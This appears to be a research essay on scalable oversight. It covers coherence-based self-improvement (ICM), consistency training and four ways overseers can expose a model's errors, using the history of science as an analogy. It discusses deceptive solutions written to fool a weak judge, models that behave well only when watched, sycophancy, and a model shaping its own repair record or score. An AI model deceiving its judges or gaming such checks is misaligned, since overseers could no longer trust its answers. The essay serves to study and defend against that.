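The ICM paper's example of the score shows how much depends on the model. It uses two pairs of opposing statements. One pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other is about whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is more harmless. Logic requires exactly one statement in each pair to be true, which leaves four of the sixteen possible labellings. One of these four labels both lying and cheating as more harmless. That labelling contains no contradiction, and ICM avoids it only because the pretrained model assigns it a low probability.

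### Measuring coherence in bits

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

Each term is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to an answer given the earlier ones. The sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set, so it is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more coherent the set. Without the minus sign, the sum is roughly the number of bits needed to encode the answers using the model's expectations. ICM's P differs in that it conditions each answer on all the others, not only the earlier ones.

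A program can find a coherent set of answers by repeatedly picking one question and answering it again in light of the current answers to the rest. Qiu and colleagues point out that when two copies of a model debate, each replying to the other's latest argument, they follow the same procedure with two questions.

An experiment by Qiu and colleagues suggests that coherence can help a weak judge. They had GPT-5 write honest solutions to hard mathematics problems, and also deliberately wrong but convincing ones. A judge model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it evaluated them one at a time. When the researchers instead measured how much several solutions on related topics raised one another's probability, the honest ones scored higher. But GPT-5 had been instructed to deceive, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the measure would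 detect deception that a model had learned in training.

### A model trained on the chemistry of 1770

The natural objection is that a search for coherence may settle on a coherent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. Qiu and colleagues reply that the search starts from a pretrained model, which carries information from its training data, so answers that contradict the data score badly. Stronger reasoning should also expose contradictions that a weaker model would miss. They add that false ideologies have almost always failed because they did not fit new observations.

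We can test this reply with a hypothetical model trained on the chemistry texts of 1770. It has to explain how charcoal burns, how mercury turns into a calx, and how the calx becomes metal again. It can answer each question with phlogiston or oxygen. (Nobody had identified oxygen yet, so "oxygen" here means something taken from the air, as Rey had proposed in 1630.) Suppose the first answer is phlogiston with probability 0.9. Each later answer matches the earlier ones with probability 0.9 if they all agree, and is equally likely to be phlogiston or oxygen if they don't.

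| Answers | Probability | Coherence in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Phlogiston, phlogiston, phlogiston | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 | −0.46 |
| Oxygen, oxygen, oxygen | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | −3.63 |
| Phlogiston, oxygen, phlogiston | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045 | −4.47 |

The search picks the false theory over the muddled set because the false theory scores highest of the eight possible sets. The reply is right that the model's training data constrained the search, but the data pushed it toward the false theory.

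Qiu and colleagues require the true answers to be more coherent than an average set drawn from the model, and warn that the search may otherwise settle on a coherent falsehood. In the example, an average set scores −1.46 bits and the true set scores −3.63, so the condition fails. But an overseer who does not know the true answers cannot calculate their score, and so cannot check whether the condition holds.

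Better reasoning might help if the model also had to explain why a calx weighs more than its metal. Suppose the oxygen theory gives this fact a probability of 0.9. The phlogiston answers still score higher unless they give it a probability below 0.1, and a chemist can easily assign more than that by supposing that the metal also absorbs something. With two such facts, the oxygen answers score higher if phlogiston gives each a probability below 0.3. Enough such observations would therefore favour oxygen, which supports the remark about ideologies, but they would have to come from experiments, not from the search.

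Current models' training text contains far more accurate science, so the example may seem unfair to them. ICM's score of 90.9% on common misconceptions is evidence that a model need not repeat whatever many people believe. But people have already corrected those misconceptions in writing, whereas almost nobody had corrected phlogiston in 1770. Researchers could test the example by applying ICM to a language model trained only on old texts, if they can build one that is good enough at science.

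### What the theorem guarantees

Qiu and colleagues' main theorem applies to developers who have some correct labels and use coherence to help choose among sets of answers. It covers methods that prefer sets with short descriptions, with length measured by a probability model. The best worst-case guarantee comes from using the probability model closest to the source of the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest one available.

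This guarantee is a lower bound on accuracy. Qiu and colleagues stress that another method could do better in typical cases and that they have not compared the alternatives experimentally. In the theorem, "accuracy" means agreement with answers from the assumed source, so if the source is what chemists wrote in 1770, the phlogiston answers count as accurate.

A related bound shows how much depends on correct labels. With N of them, the accuracy is at least

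1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N)

with probability 1 − δ, where G = −2χ + log₂ e and χ is the coherence of the true answers. If χ is −100 bits and δ is 0.05, the bound is below zero until there are about 412 correct labels, and it reaches 90% only at about 41,000. Without any labels it guarantees nothing. Qiu and colleagues suggest that maximising coherence alone can achieve much the same as training with labels, but they present this as a conjecture.

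Their experiments also show that too much optimisation can make answers worse. A small model that repeatedly revised its answers to 100 mathematics problems improved from 24.9% to 35.6% correct on average over 40 rounds. The average of each run's best round was 45.9%, which means that many runs ended below their best. Someone without the correct answers would not know when to stop. In a test that the researchers call lightly cherry-picked, Claude 3.5 Haiku revised its answers to twelve scientific and four emotional questions over 2,048 rounds. The answers grew more alike, and the model ended up describing photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation".

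### The case for training models to be consistent

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train language models for self-consistency much more widely. Many faults become visible only when someone compares several answers. A sycophantic model, for example, changes its answer to suit the user's opinion, and each answer may look reasonable by itself. Pres and colleagues would score each pair of related answers 0 if consistent and −1 if inconsistent, and add this score to the usual training objective.

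The proposal has a sound basis. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and a judge can know this without knowing which. But training a model to pass a check makes the check less informative. Lakatos gave a theory no credit for fitting data that its defenders had adjusted it to fit, and the same reasoning applies to a model that has learned to avoid contradictions.

Pres and colleagues recommend combining consistency training with training on correct data, because a model could satisfy the consistency score by giving overcautious answers that never contradict anything. They also acknowledge that a model could follow a coherent but unsafe policy, such as behaving well only under scrutiny, and they cite an experiment in which consistency training made deliberately flawed models more sycophantic. They answer that a model trained to describe itself faithfully would be easier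 to oversee and might report an intention to deceive. That would be very useful if it worked, but the training would have to reward true descriptions, not just ones that fit the behaviour an overseer sees.

### Four means of exposing an error

The historical errors were discovered in ways that overseers might copy. The table separates what researchers have tested on AI systems from what is still an analogy with the history of science.

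| Means | Historical example | Tested on AI systems | Still an analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New measurements | Eclipse photographs ruled out Vulcan | Comparing a model's answers with known ones | Choosing measurements when the model knows more than the judge |
| Independent rivals | Lavoisier's theory replaced phlogiston | How often different models make the same mistake | Using a rival model to expose a false theory |
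| New tasks | Hall's law of gravity, fitted to Mercury, failed for the Moon | Fine-tuning an orbit model to predict forces | Judging the results when nobody knows the law |
| A record of repairs | Vulcan failed to appear on the predicted dates | Registers of hypotheses kept by research agents | Using the record to detect a false core claim |

### Measurements outside the training data

An overseer could record the model's prediction of an experiment's result before running the experiment. This works best for questions that are hard to answer but easy to check. Le Verrier's calculations were beyond most astronomers, but Galle needed only one night with a telescope and a star chart to find Neptune.

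In *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, Abram (2026) recommends problems of this kind because the alternatives are poor. If scientists have already solved a problem, the system may just look up the solution. If they haven't, there may be no correct answer to compare with. Choosing problems solved after the model's training cutoff doesn't rule out looking up the solution, because the result may have leaked earlier through lecture slides, forum posts or recorded talks, or the system may find it online. Testing only on new papers helps, but papers from different months may differ in difficulty.

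Abram also proposes planting errors in published papers, including errors that are algebraically consistent but physically wrong, such as a formula applied outside its range. This could measure how often a consistency check misses a coherent error. Scoring is awkward because a system that finds a real mistake in the original paper would seem to have raised a false alarm. People can also plant only errors they understand.

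Experiments are slow and expensive, and they help only if the competing theories predict different results. Planetary positions could not show whether the Earth moved, and rusting iron could not distinguish Cavendish's theory from Lavoisier's. A judge who understands less than the model may not know which experiment would be decisive. If the judge asks the model, it may suggest one that its own theory is bound to pass. If the result is unfavourable, the model can blame the equipment. The judge may be unable to tell whether the equipment is at fault, as it was when OPERA measured neutrinos travelling faster than light, or the theory is wrong, as Newtonian gravity was when astronomers proposed the planet Vulcan to explain Mercury's orbit.

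### Rival models and shared mistakes

Asking several models is much cheaper than running an experiment, but their agreement is strong evidence only if they are likely to make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On Helm (71 models), two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On HuggingFace (349 models), the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably also agree more often than chance. But models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies and, on HuggingFace, shared designs and similar sizes.

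How much this matters also depends on how often models are wrong together. Take two models that are each right 80% of the time on questions with four choices. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on 4% of questions, and an answer they agreed on would be right 98% of the time. Suppose instead that they are both wrong on 15% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, as on Helm. They are then both right on 75% of questions and share a wrong answer on 9%, so an agreed answer is right only 89% of the time. Agreement still helps, but the risk of error is more than five times what an overseer would calculate by assuming independence.

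Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The typical correlation for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, according to earlier research cited in the paper. If the three models' errors are equally large, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by about 15%, compared with 67% for independent forecasters. Some of the correlation may come from unforeseeable events, which would make all forecasters wrong in the same direction. The correlation was about the same (0.78) after the researchers removed questions whose answers the models might have seen in training.

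Using a model as a judge causes a further problem. Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers and found that this overrated models less accurate than the judge, because the judge accepted mistakes it shared with them. It also underrated models more accurate than the judge, because the judge marked their correct answers wrong wherever it was mistaken. A judge trained on Stahl's chemistry would have made this second kind of error when grading Lavoisier. Overseers should expect the same error when the judge knows less than the model.

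These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so they do not show how often newer models share mistakes. But if more accurate models continue to make more similar errors, adding better models to the panel will help less than you would expect from their accuracy.

An overseer could get a more independent rival by training one on different data, though this may cost as much as training the original model. Even this may not be enough, since the programs that shared KataGo's blind spot had trained separately. Separate data also does not replace a different idea. Lavoisier had read much the same chemistry as the phlogistonists, but he worked from another core claim and designed experiments around it. An overseer might therefore instruct a model to develop an alternative theory and find where its predictions differ. But if the model cannot think of the right alternative, the overseer may mistake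 its failure for evidence that none exists.

### Transfer to new tasks

Overseers can also test whether a model can apply its knowledge to a task it wasn't trained on. Vafa and colleagues did this with the inductive bias probe, and Abram suggests changing the conditions of a familiar physics problem so that looking up the usual solution no longer helps. If overseers can vary the difficulty gradually, they can see where the model starts to fail, which is more informative than a single score.

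Checking the model's own explanations for consistency would be a weaker test. Using the orbit model as an example, Pres and colleagues propose training such a model to state the rule behind its predictions, then checking that the rule reproduces those predictions. Kepler's ellipses would pass this check in the simulated solar systems, but no one could have used them to find Neptune.

The main difficulty is preparing tasks with answers the overseer can trust. The orbit researchers could calculate the forces from Newton's law, but someone overseeing a model that has gone beyond known physics would have no such source. The overseer could use easier tasks with known answers and hope that performance on them carries over to harder ones. This is risky because caloric theory passed many such tests in calorimetry, acoustics and the theory of engines.

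A failed test can also mislead, because the model may have learned the relevant fact but failed to use it, or the fine-tuning examples may have suggested a different task, as happened with the poems about the sun. This is Duhem's problem again, where one of the auxiliary hypotheses is that the test works as intended.

### A record of repairs and predictions

Finally, an overseer could record each time the model explains away a contrary result, noting what the model had predicted, which assumption it changed, and what new observation would count against the change. After some months, the overseer could compare the number of these changes with the number of new predictions that came true. This applies Lakatos's test to a model. Only the record-keeping has been tried so far, in tests of the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, where agents recorded and abandoned hypotheses. Nobody has shown that such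 a record can reveal a false core claim.

Consistency training makes it harder to keep a record of contradictions. When ICM finds two contradictory labels, it changes one or both. Like some repairs to scientific theories, this removes the contradiction without adding a new prediction. Developers could log these changes and send a sample of the affected examples for independent checking, which would cost little compared with training. But once the model has learned from the final labels, its answers won't show that there was a contradiction.

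The record must also list the results, because research agents often left results unused without comment. Software can list them, but someone still has to decide which ones conflict with the theory. If only the model understands the subject well enough to decide, it controls what goes into the record.

A model with more information than its judge could also improve its score by making predictions that are new to the judge but unlikely to be wrong, perhaps because the answers were in its training text. The overseer could ask for predictions that a rival theory contradicts, but only if there is a rival theory. Even an honest record of predictions and repairs can mislead. Laplace's theory of sound would have counted in favor of the false caloric theory in 1823, while the Copernicans' correct claim about the distance of the stars would have been listed as an unconfirmed repair until 1838.
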